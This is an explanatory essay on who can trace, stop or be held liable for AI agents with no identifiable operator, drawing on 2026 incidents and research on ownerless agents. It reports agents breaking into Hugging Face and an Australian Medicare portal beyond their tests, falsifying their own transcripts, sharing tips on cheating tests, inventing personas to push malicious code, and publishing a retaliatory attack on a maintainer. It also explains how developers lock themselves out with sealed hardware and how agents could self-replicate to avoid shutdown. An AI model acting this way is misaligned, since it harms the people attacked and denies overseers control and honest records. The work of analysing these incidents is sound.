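# Accountability for Autonomous AI Agents with No Identifiable Operator

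## Operators, and four ways an agent can be without one

An AI agent is an AI model combined with software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as browsing the web, sending messages, running code or making payments. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) likens a language model to a copilot, which produces content on request, and an agent to an autopilot, which pursues a goal with little supervision. Most agents have an operator, the person or organisation that deploys the agent, sets its task and can change or stop it. When the agent does harm, the operator is the natural party to complain to.

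Some agents have no operator that anyone can identify. The operator may be hiding, dead, or unaware that the agent is no longer under their control, and a few designers aim to build agents that no person can control. Lawyers and security engineers both have to consider whether anyone can trace such an agent, stop it or obtain compensation for what it does. Much of the evidence comes from cybercrime, where investigators have long dealt with people who do not want to be found.

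### The parties behind a working agent

Five parties matter most. The developer trained the model. The model vendor runs the model on its own servers and sells access through customer accounts. The operator deploys the agent. The host owns or rents out the computer that runs the agent's software. The user makes requests of the agent, within any limits the operator has set. One person or organization can hold several of these roles. Anthropic both develops the Claude models and sells access to them, and a hobbyist who runs an agent on a home computer is its operator, host and user.

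More often the roles are split. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly typical arrangement that the researchers built to test. Their agents used OpenClaw, a free program that connects a model to memory, tools and messaging services. Each agent ran day and night on a virtual machine at the cloud company Fly.io. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus and others used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The agents talked to people over Discord and had email accounts at ProtonMail.

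A small business could copy this set-up and buy its access to Kimi from Fireworks AI, which serves open models on its own machines. Four companies would then have a role in one agent: Moonshot AI, which trained Kimi, as developer; Fireworks AI as vendor; Fly.io as host; and the business itself as operator. Many packaged agent products also run on a model that another company trained. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that nearly all of the 30 widely used agents they examined relied on three families of models (GPT, Claude and Gemini).

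Each party sees a different part of what the agent does. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes the positions of vendor, operator and victim in detail, and the table adds the other parties.

| Party | What it can see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Nothing of the agent's use, unless it also sells access | Decide how to train and release a model; it cannot recall a downloaded copy |
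| Model vendor | Text going into and out of the model, with the time, session and account | Warn the customer, slow the account down or suspend it |
| Operator | Potentially everything: task, tools, memory, machine and results | Change the agent or stop it |
| Host | The customer's account and payments, and traffic to and from the machine | Switch the machine off |
| User | The agent's replies and whatever else the operator shows | Make requests |
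| Person harmed | The email, phone call or network traffic that arrives | Keep a copy, block the sender, complain |

The vendor sees the model's text but not the actions that follow from it, while the person harmed sees the actions but does not know which vendor or account is behind them. Chocron and colleagues call this the observability gap, and neither side can close it alone. The person harmed may not even realise an agent is involved, since most of the products Staufer and colleagues examined do not disclose by default that they are AI.

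### Three questions inside accountability

Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The example raises questions about how the user can monitor the agent, whether the user can intervene, and who is liable if something goes wrong. It helps to separate three questions that people tend to group under the word "accountable": who must answer for the agent, who can stop it, and who can pay for the harm.

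Even when everyone involved is known, the person responsible for an agent may not be the one best placed to stop it or the one able to pay for the harm. Suppose a student runs an agent on a rented server, and it starts deleting a shop's customer records while the student is asleep. The student is responsible, but the host or the vendor is in the best position to stop the agent. The student also has no savings to compensate the shop. The host and the vendor have money, but they may owe the shop nothing.

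In large organisations too, the party responsible for an agent may be unable to stop it. According to *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), regulators argue that responsibility belongs with the agent's deployer, not the model vendor. Practitioners in the same study said that deployers find it hard to monitor every agent, and they feared agents "tasking themselves indefinitely" with no clear human owner to shut them down.

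### Four conditions

An operator may be **hidden**. Somebody runs the agent, reads its output and could stop it, but conceals their identity. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) mentions anonymous shell companies and decentralised networks as ways to do this. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) adds anonymous cryptocurrency addresses, and gives escaping liability for the agent's accidents and avoiding tax as motives. Concealment can also be simple. In early 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun offered code to open-source projects under a name that led to no known person.

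An agent is **abandoned** when it had an operator and no longer does. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, a work of speculative design, list three ways this can happen: the owner dies, the owner loses the cryptographic keys that control the agent, or the online collective that owned it dissolves. An owner could also go bankrupt or lose interest. The agent then keeps operating until the money for its computer and model runs out, which can take a long time if it earns its own. A harmless agent may become harmful. Hu and Fangting point out that no one monitors or corrects the agent once the operator is gone, while its surroundings keep changing and newer models replace the one it started with.

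In the third condition the agent has **left its operator's control**. The operator exists and is often reputable, but may not have noticed. This happened in July 2026 to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise using models from several developers. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the open internet. One agent invented several people and used them to press a volunteer on the code-sharing site GitHub to accept malicious code. The activity began on 25 July. AISI had full power to stop the agents throughout, but did not know it needed to until 28 July, when its monitoring flagged traffic through the anonymity network Tor. It then ended every run within an hour.

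AISI had deliberately given those agents internet access, and none of them broke out of its test machines. An agent can therefore leave its operator's control without escaping to another computer, and in quite ordinary ways. Shapira and colleagues saw agents turn short requests into background processes with no stopping condition and then report the job as done. Fagan discusses a more drastic possibility, raised by the economist Tyler Cowen, in which an agent launches a second agent without being told to. If nothing in the second agent points back to the first, then, like a pet that has got out without a tag, it carries nothing to identify its owner.

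Lastly, an agent can be **ownerless by design**, meaning that whoever set it up made sure no person holds the keys needed to direct or stop it. The agent's software usually generates its own keys inside a sealed area of a computer chip, as Hu and Fangting describe. Even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract the keys or look inside that area.

### Unknown operators, absent operators and disputed blame

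An agent may be controlled by an operator whom investigators have not identified, or it may have no one controlling it. If the operator is hidden, better evidence can reveal who it is. If the agent was abandoned or was designed to have no owner, even a flawless investigation may find only that the operator has died or that the programmer has no access to the agent. An agent that is no longer under its operator's control is an intermediate case, because the operator can often be found and, once told, may be able to help.

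The four conditions look alike from the outside. Someone who receives a threatening email from an agent cannot tell whether the agent has a hidden operator or none. An agent can also move from one condition to another. For example, if a hidden operator goes to prison and the agent keeps running, it becomes an abandoned agent.

Existing rules tend to assume that an agent has an operator. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) compares the policies of six open-source software projects. Only two, LLVM and matplotlib, explicitly address agents that act by themselves; the other four place responsibility on "the contributor" and do not cover cases where no human contributor exists. The paper finds the same gap in the European Union's AI Act, which divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. Leibo and colleagues consider a law that would require every agent to have a human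 or corporate sponsor. They think it attractive but insufficient, because it fails when no sponsor can be found.

People often use the same name for a different dispute, over which of several known parties is at fault. In one of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, an agent wrecked its owner's email system at someone else's request. The fault could lie with the person who asked, the owner who set no access controls, the programmers who gave the agent such wide powers, or the company that trained the model. Kate Crawford, a researcher at the University of Southern California, calls this kind of argument a "shell game" (quoted in Ahmed, *‘Going rogue’*, 2026). *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) makes the related point that harm can result from a long chain of steps that no single company controlled from end to end. These disputes are hard to settle, but a court can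 identify and summon every party, whereas an agent with no identifiable operator leaves too few defendants.

### The invoice agent

An invented example shows why it matters whether an agent has an identifiable operator. The invoice agent sells website repairs. It scans small businesses' sites for faults, emails the owners an offer, makes the repair and collects a fee. It runs on a rented server, calls a model through a vendor account and pays for both out of its earnings. One day it starts sending invoices to people who never ordered anything, including one for £480 to a dentist in Leeds, and threatens them with debt collectors if they don't pay.

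In the version where the operator is hidden, a man rented the server under a false name and withdraws the takings every Friday. He knows about the threats because he wrote them into the agent's instructions. He is accountable for them, could stop them in a minute, and has the money, so the dentist is missing only his name.

In the abandoned version, a freelance web designer launched the agent as an honest sideline and died in March. Her family has never heard of it. The agent's fees still cover its hosting bill, so the host has no reason to close the account. In June the vendor replaces the model with a newer one, orders fall, and the agent starts sending false invoices. Her estate may hold some money, but nobody reads the agent's mailbox or has the passwords. Only the host and the vendor can still cut the agent off.

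Suppose a web-design firm with a registered office and an insurer runs the agent and checks its revenue each morning. Without the firm's knowledge, the agent has spent some of its earnings on a second server, where a copy of its software sends the invoices. In this version, the agent has left the firm's control. The firm is answerable and can probably pay, but switching off the server it knows about won't stop the invoices.

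An agent can be ownerless by design. Suppose a programmer places an agent on a network of sealed machines, publicly announces the launch under his own name, and gives up all access. A court might hold him responsible for the launch, but he cannot log in or open the wallet that holds the agent's earnings.

### The objection to "rogue"

Several writers think it is a mistake to speak of agents without operators, because some company always built the agent and switched it on. The argument gained force in the summer of 2026, when headlines described AI "going rogue" after incidents such as the intrusion into the company Hugging Face by agents from an OpenAI test. Ahmed argues that the phrase is convenient for AI companies because people who believe that agents act by themselves overlook human responsibility. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* lists the human decisions behind the OpenAI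 case: people turned off the safeguards, set some tasks that no model had ever solved, left a route to the internet open and did not watch the agents. Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, compares such tests to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog, and argues that no sensible person would say the dog had gone rogue if it jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars.

AISI's account of its own incident supports much of this. It had switched off the developers' filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the intended task look impossible. These conditions do not fully explain the agents' behavior, because in other runs they behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this sort of conduct "genie behavior." Martin, formerly Britain's cyber security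 chief, finds in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that neither "rogue" nor "autonomous" quite fits an agent that pursues its assigned task by means its operator would have forbidden. He prefers to start from the principle that someone owns every agent and is responsible for it. In this case that was AISI, rather than the laboratories whose models it was testing, because the operation was AISI's. He concedes that the principle will be hard to apply.

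The objection applies when an agent has left its operator's control. In that case, a known organisation launched the agent, and calling the agent "rogue" can hide that organisation's negligence. But the objection establishes only who is accountable, and doesn't address how to handle the agent in the days before the operator notices the loss of control.

In the other three conditions, its premise is still true but less useful. Fagan accepts that every autonomous tool originates with people, but still treats some tools as untraceable, for instance when the company that made a tool's distant ancestor has dissolved. The man behind the hidden invoice agent is as responsible as AISI was, but the dentist has nowhere to send the complaint. In the other two cases, the web designer is dead, and the programmer deserves blame for the launch but cannot undo it.

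## Recorded cases in which an agent's operator was unknown

In 2026 agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, attacked a programmer in a blog post and gained access to an Australian government website. None of the people affected knew at first who ran the agent, and the Australians did not know that anything had happened. Their problem was attribution, which means establishing, with a stated degree of confidence, which machine, account, person or organisation was behind an act. In each case the victim had at most part of the evidence and somebody else had the rest. The time it took to identify the operator depended mostly on how the evidence was brought together.

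### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs a website where researchers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced that an intruder had entered part of its internal systems, and that autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole operation. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff used AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, and within hours they had a timeline and a list of the credentials (passwords and access keys) that the intruder had touched.

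The evidence did not show Hugging Face who was responsible for the intrusion. The agents worked from many short-lived machines and took their instructions through public web services, which anyone can use. Hugging Face also did not know which model powered them. If someone had bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model, its vendor would have logs and a customer account to search, but with an open-weight model there might be no vendor. The company brought in forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but its notice named no suspect.

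The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing their hacking skills on machines that should have had no internet access. OpenAI held far more evidence than Hugging Face did, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes some of it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for six days. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another. They estimated that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 of those had joined the attack.

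OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that its agents began using a stranger's account at an outside storage company on 9 July, to hold credentials and other material, and that they compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but for several days OpenAI did not connect the news with its own agents. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

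Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research network. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test and found the outside storage account, which contained Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face again, and this time the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because its investigators knew that an intruder had taken them. The investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers. OpenAI announced that it was responsible on 21 July.

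The credentials identified the operator because both companies could recognise them. They worked as an accidental canary. A canary is a distinctive signal that a victim plants for an agent to read so that a vendor can later find it in its own logs. The server name was a weaker clue. Even if Hugging Face's investigators had recognised it as OpenAI's, they might reasonably have concluded that the intruder had also broken into OpenAI, which was true. Only someone with access to OpenAI's records could tell that the agents had started there.

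OpenAI was partly lucky to investigate when it did. The alert of 19 July concerned agents that were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI regards as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face. Without that attack, the company might have taken much longer to look. It had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June its staff linked suspicious network traffic to the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July staff found that someone had taken over the server that the agents used as a message board. They took it offline and fixed the weaknesses they knew of. They resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the public internet again the next day.

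Even the operator's records had flaws. To hide how they had solved their tasks, some agents found a way to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. That is too few to cast doubt on OpenAI's responsibility, but investigators can no longer assume that an agent has not altered its logs.

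One other victim became public on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. A security executive at Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a customer's system, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026).

### The MJ Rathbun agent

In February 2026 the agent MJ Rathbun used a GitHub account to propose a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a matplotlib maintainer, closed the proposal. The agent responded by posting a link to a blog entry it had written, which accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

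Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, explains how he used the timestamped record of everything the agent had done in public. A reader had sent him a method for charting the agent's activity on GitHub. The chart showed that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from a Tuesday evening to a Friday morning, and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously at the time. He could not tell from the chart whether somebody had instructed the agent to retaliate against people who rejected its code, and he thought it possible either way.

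Charting the agent's actions by time of day also did not help Shambaugh find its operator. Working hours can reveal a person's time zone, but the agent ran through the night, and Shambaugh concluded that the pattern mostly reflected the habits of the American users it was replying to. The agent's own statements were also unhelpful, since in one comment it wrote both that its operator had told it to stop wasting effort on arguments with maintainers and that it had deployed itself. Shambaugh advised readers not to give the comment much weight.

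The rest of the evidence was spread across several companies. GitHub presumably had the details given at sign-up, and a hosting company had a customer's account. Each model vendor had less than usual, because the agent switched between models from several providers. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) quotes Shambaugh as saying that "No one company had the full picture of what this AI was doing". A vendor that searched its logs would have found parts of a conversation about matplotlib, perhaps not including the attack.

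Shambaugh had no quick way to make these companies search their records, so he asked anyone who ran an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs, and said they could reply anonymously. To prove the claim, they had to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. An impostor could not pass this test, but passing it shows only that a person controls the agent, not who that person is.

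The operator came forward anonymously by 21 February, about ten days after the attack. Nobody appears to have named the person publicly since, so Shambaugh would still need to identify a defendant if he wanted to sue over the post. According to its GitHub profile, the agent would stop all activity, and the operator deleted the virtual machine and the server it had run on. This ended the nuisance, but the deletion also destroyed the best evidence of what the agent's instructions had been. Shambaugh had asked to see the history of SOUL.md, the file that holds an OpenClaw agent's standing instructions, but nobody can now check any copy the operator supplies against the original machine.

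### Access to Australian government websites

In the Australian case, the operator discovered the incident before the victim did. In June 2026, OpenAI was training and testing an internal model by giving it research questions. One question asked how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had difficulty finding the figures. It then found a way into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The service belongs to Services Australia, a government agency.

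The best record of what followed is almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the dates. The agent got in between about four and five in the morning on 19 June, Australian eastern time, and nobody at Services Australia noticed. The prime minister gave the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States.

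After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI began reviewing its billions of earlier training and test runs. By 12 August its security team had written up the Medicare incident. OpenAI told Services Australia on 10 September by emailing the agency's address for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and found the message on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The news reached the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate national cyber security nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

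Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays Guardian reporting, says that Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on 24 September.

The email came 83 days after the access. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the incident in its records, and at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had delayed telling Australia because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, and that it had since learned it is better to pass on partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon also agreed with a suggestion that the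 breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face intrusion and the risks of AI agents. An agent from the same company had been inside an Australian government system five weeks earlier, but the government did not learn of it until seven weeks after the notice.

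A victim who learns of an incident from the operator also depends on the operator to say what happened. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. On 28 September it published an apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The extracts in Gibson state that the model did retrieve credentials, along with internal files and aggregate statistics. Both versions say that the model did not reach individual patients' records. Services Australia could test for itself whether the weakness existed, but it first heard from OpenAI what the agent had done with that weakness.

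The apology covered three other Australian bodies, and by the October hearing the total had risen to at least five government websites. Some of those contacts were minor. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents seem to have obtained only published material, and their attempts to get around access controls failed. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and was spending over $500,000 a day on having AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for further incidents, according to Information Age. An operator can do this only if it has kept its records and can afford to search them, and a hobbyist with one agent on a rented server probably meets neither condition.

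### An operator that outsiders identified

Outsiders have sometimes worked out who operated a group of agents before the operator said anything. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes one case, in which AI agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language site about programming, as a message board for sharing tips on how to cheat in tests. They made more than 15,000 edits. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, concluded that the agents were OpenAI's, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters reported the story.

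The researchers had two main clues that OpenAI ran the agents. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone can register such a name, including someone who wants to embarrass OpenAI. The stronger clue was that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to known OpenAI addresses came to the site, which suggested that staff had noticed the agents and shut them down. Unnamed OpenAI employees, speaking without the company's approval, also told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks.

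### Times to attribution compared

| Case | Condition | Who held the missing evidence | Time to attribution | How it came |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents left their operator's control | OpenAI | 9 days from the first command on Hugging Face's machines; 4 from its public notice | OpenAI investigated an alert and compared findings with Hugging Face |
| MJ Rathbun | Hidden operator | The operator; in part GitHub, the host and several vendors | About 10 days until the operator spoke; apparently no public name | The operator answered a public appeal |
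| Services Australia | Agent left its operator's control | OpenAI | 83 days from access to email | OpenAI reviewed old runs and emailed the agency |
| DseWiki | Agents left their operator's control | OpenAI and its employees | Over two months after moderators began deleting pages | Researchers and Reuters; OpenAI then confirmed |

These times are only roughly comparable because each is measured from a different kind of starting point. They suggest that the quality of the victim's investigation made little difference to how soon it learned who operated the agent. Hugging Face had a detailed log and professional help, but it did not name anyone in its notice. Services Australia had not begun to investigate. Both found out when OpenAI knew enough to tell them and decided to do so.

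These cases are on record because someone solved them, so they don't show that operators of harmful agents usually become known within a few weeks or months. When an operator stays silent, the victim may file the incident as an ordinary intrusion by an unknown person, or may never notice it, and either way it isn't counted among these cases. No one knows how many such incidents there are.

OpenAI also had reasons to own up that many operators lack. It has customers, a reputation, and thousands of employees who might talk to a reporter. It also has legal duties. Nolan notes that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and that the European Commission had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki. Even so, the company took at least 29 days to tell Australia what it had found. A fraudster has no such reasons to come forward and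 could go to prison for doing so. The person behind MJ Rathbun, who chose to speak anonymously, is closer to the usual hidden operator.

Even after an operator admits responsibility, it can control what outsiders see. OpenAI set the range of dates that METR could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR says the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions except where it notes otherwise. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for future access. METR says it was aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in again, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions.

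None of the four cases involved an agent that was abandoned or ownerless by design, so they offer no direct evidence about either condition. The invoice agent example gives some idea of how the outcome would differ. If the agent belongs to the web-design firm, the firm may spot the unexplained invoices in its records and write to the dentist, as OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. If the man with the false name is behind it, he will not reply to a public appeal like Shambaugh's, because the fraud is his own. If the agent was abandoned, nobody can answer. If it runs on the sealed machines, the dentist could find the programmer's name in a minute, but that would not stop the invoices.

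## Agents designed to have no owner

A small group of programmers is trying to build agents that nobody can direct, including the programmers. Their first difficulty is proving that they have given up control. A developer can promise to forget an agent's password, but nobody can check whether the developer kept a copy.

The design combines three technologies. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many independent computers keep and check, so no single company can alter it. A wallet is a secret cryptographic key that authorises payments from an address on that record. The agent generates its keys inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or change.

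The agent needs a wallet because it can't open a bank account. *The Agent Economy* (2026) points out that agents have no legal status and cannot obtain government identification. The wallet key never leaves the sealed area, so nobody else can spend the agent's money.

### How developers lock themselves out

Giving an agent sole control of a social media account is harder than giving it sole control of a wallet, because whoever opened the account knows the password. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* explains how the developers of TEE_HEE, an agent that posted on X (formerly Twitter), dealt with this. They gave software in a trusted execution environment the password to an email account that had no recovery options. The software replaced the password with one it generated itself. It then logged in to X, changed that password too, linked the X account to the email address, and removed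 every phone number, connected app and open session that might have let the developers back in.

The chip then issued a signed certificate identifying the exact software it was running. Anyone could compare the certificate with the published code and check that the developers had left themselves no secret way in. The check depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, and it covers only what happens inside the chip. TEE_HEE's model ran elsewhere, and the agent reached it through a company called OpenRouter. The developers also limited the experiment. The software released the passwords to them after seven days, and they could stop the agent at any time by unplugging the one machine it ran on.

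An agent meant to last would need an income and more than one machine. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of independence. At level 1, an operator pays for everything and can shut the agent down by withdrawing its credentials. A level 2 agent pays its own bills, but its host can still switch it off. At level 3, the agent rents new servers and copies itself onto them. It survives as long as it starts copies faster than hosts shut them down. A level 4 agent can also rewrite its own code and methods when conditions change, for example when a website bans it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no agent has reached level 4.

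If an agent's key never leaves one chip, the key is lost when the chip fails. To avoid this, the agent has to copy the key to another sealed machine or rely on a service that manages keys. If one person controls that service, that person becomes the agent's owner.

The agent's profits may also lead back to a person. Qu and colleagues consider three arrangements: each copy of the agent keeps what it earns, all the copies share a wallet that the developer set up, or each copy pays the developer a share. They expect the versions that pay the developer to appear first, since developers have more reason to build them. Calling such an agent ownerless would be odd, and any payments it made on a public blockchain would leave a trail.

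### Why people build them

Hu, Liu and Rong (2025), in *Trustless Autonomy*, interviewed 13 people with experience deploying agents on this kind of infrastructure, for 60 to 90 minutes each. They also analysed ten public recordings of talks and panels, eight of them from a 2025 conference on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains. They recruited interviewees by emailing known developers and asking for referrals, so the study is a good guide to what committed builders think but not to how widely others share their views.

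The main motive for designing agents without owners was distrust of people. In cryptocurrency markets, the creator of a token can sell a large holding without warning and leave other investors with almost nothing. One developer said people trust an agent not to do this because no human can access its wallet. Other interviewees disliked the power of large technology companies, or wanted an agent that would keep carrying out a group's spending policy after its members left.

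This is a reasonable case. A charity's treasurer can steal its money, take a bribe or give in to a threat. If no human holds the key, there is nobody to bribe or threaten for it, and donors can check every payment on the blockchain. On a smaller scale, TEE_HEE's developers similarly wanted to show the agent's followers that no person was secretly writing its posts.

The seal protects the agent from its owner but not from everyone else. An agent that reads social media can still absorb false information there. One interviewee described how people without a key flooded an agent's feed with messages about a token until its stored memory recorded the token as the agent's own. The seal also prevents an honest developer from repairing the damage. The chip's certificate doesn't help, because it shows which software is running, not whether the model makes good decisions.

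One interviewee said it is technically very difficult to prove that an agent has shut down for good and won't start again somewhere else. Another thought his team remained legally responsible for an agent because they kept it running, even though someone else had launched the token associated with it. A third suggested that a group of keyholders could approve upgrades to an agent or freeze it. If the keyholders couldn't spend the agent's money, this would keep much of the protection against theft. But they could still stop the agent, which is what the strictest builders want to avoid.

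Some leading figures in cryptocurrency reject the stricter aim. In February 2026 the developer Sigil Wen announced that he had built an AI that earns its own existence and replicates without a human. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, replied "Bro, this is wrong", according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*. CryptoRank reports that he objected to the risk of taking AI out of human feedback loops.

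### Spore.fun

The most ambitious system run so far is Spore.fun, which a team from the computing network Phala launched in December 2024. Hu and Rong (2025) followed it for four months and interviewed two of its developers for *Spore in the Wild*. Each agent issued its own "meme coin", a token that people buy mainly to speculate, and paid for its server with the proceeds. An agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings if its token reached a total value of $500,000, but had to shut down if the token didn't reach that value within a set period, such as 14 days.

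The original agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 2025 it was the only one still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

Nobody dictated the agents' posts or trades, but the agents needed a lot of human help. Automated traders ruined the early launches by buying up new tokens as soon as they appeared, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice. The developers could also terminate any agent at will, according to the case study, and one interviewee told Hu and colleagues that the server stopped running any agent whose token fell in value for two weeks.

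Hu and Rong have since described the same system differently, writing in *Sovereign Agents* (2026) and *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026) that even the original developers cannot terminate the agents. The case study is better evidence because it draws on interviews with the people who built the system. Phala also says that its own servers host the agents, so at least one identifiable company could have switched them off.

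### The governance vacuum

Spore.fun is the main example of a working agent in an argument that Hu and Rong published in May 2026. They claim that agents like these create a "governance vacuum", which existing law cannot fill. The argument runs as follows:

1. Existing rules for AI, from licences to prison sentences, work by telling an identifiable person what to do and expecting the agent to change as a result.
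2. An agent may have no identifiable person behind it. Hu and Rong call this the accountability gap.
3. Even if investigators find the person, he or she may have no power to change or stop the agent. This is the incapacitation gap.
4. Either gap is enough to defeat rules of this kind.
5. Control therefore has to come from the technical systems that agents run on, for example through built-in limits on the resources an agent can use.

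The accountability gap comes from anonymous operators rather than from sealed chips. The team behind Spore.fun is well known, and the programmer who launched the ownerless invoice agent used his own name. MJ Rathbun ran on ordinary commercial services, yet its operator has apparently still not been publicly identified.

Hu and Rong's main example of the incapacitation gap is Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from by pooling many people's money. In 2024 a court sentenced one of its founders, Alexey Pertsev, to more than five years in prison, but the service kept running. Tornado Cash is a smart contract, a program stored on a blockchain that every computer in the network runs in the same way. Such a program is very hard to stop. Hu and Fangting give the example of The DAO, a contract on Ethereum that went wrong in 2016. To halt it, Ethereum's users had to adopt new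 rules for the entire network, and some objected.

Tornado Cash is a poor guide to AI agents, because language models do not run on blockchains as it does. One developer told Hu and colleagues that a trusted execution environment is the only workable place for such an agent. That environment runs on a particular chip in a particular building, where someone pays for the electricity. Another interviewee agreed that an agent written entirely into smart contracts would be hard to stop, but said that most agents today fail when someone cuts off their data feeds or access to a model.

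Hu and Rong cite research showing that sanctions sharply reduced the use of Tornado Cash because intermediaries complied, even though the contract itself stayed in place.

An agent has to buy or borrow more resources than a smart contract does, and many of them come from companies that a court could contact.

| What the agent needs | Example of a supplier | What the supplier can do | What the agent could use instead |
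|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed server | Phala | Switch it off, without being able to read its contents | Another host, or a marketplace such as Akash where strangers rent out computers |
| Model | OpenRouter | Refuse its requests | A vendor that asks for no account, or an open-weight model on rented chips |
| Social media account | X | Suspend it or limit its posts | Another platform, without its followers |
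| Web address | A domain registrar | Suspend the name | A new name |
| Market for its tokens | Pump.fun | Stop trading in the token | Another trading venue |
| Pounds or dollars | A payment company or currency exchange | Freeze the account | Customers who will pay in cryptocurrency |

The last column shows why the incapacitation gap could still arise. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) gives the example of Venice.ai, which sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. The company could refuse to serve an agent, but it may have no easy way to tell which requests come from that agent. A provider that hosts sealed machines has a similar problem, because it can switch off any machine but cannot look inside to see which one is sending the threats.

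In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong use the term "infrastructural hardness" for how hard it is for any one party to stop the systems an agent runs on. The same agent would be easy to stop on an ordinary cloud server and much harder on sealed machines belonging to many people. This idea is more useful than the governance vacuum because it allows for degrees. Spore.fun's wallets were hard to seize, but its agents had one host and depended on accounts at X, which requires a verified phone number from anyone who posts through its API.

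The ownerless invoice agent is most vulnerable when it collects payment. A dentist in Leeds will probably pay a £480 invoice by card or bank transfer, and both require an account that a payment company has opened for somebody. The agent could demand cryptocurrency instead, but fewer dentists would pay.

The argument's fourth step is therefore too strong. An order requiring Phala to switch off a server is also a rule addressed to an identifiable party, and it can work when the programmer is unknown or powerless. Hu and Rong's solution depends on such parties too, because somebody has to build the limits into the infrastructure. For now the incapacitation gap is mostly a prediction, since no AI agent appears to have kept running after a determined attempt by its suppliers to cut it off.

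### How long an untended agent keeps running

If nobody intervenes and an agent's costs are higher than its income, the time it has left is:

days left = balance ÷ (daily cost − daily income)

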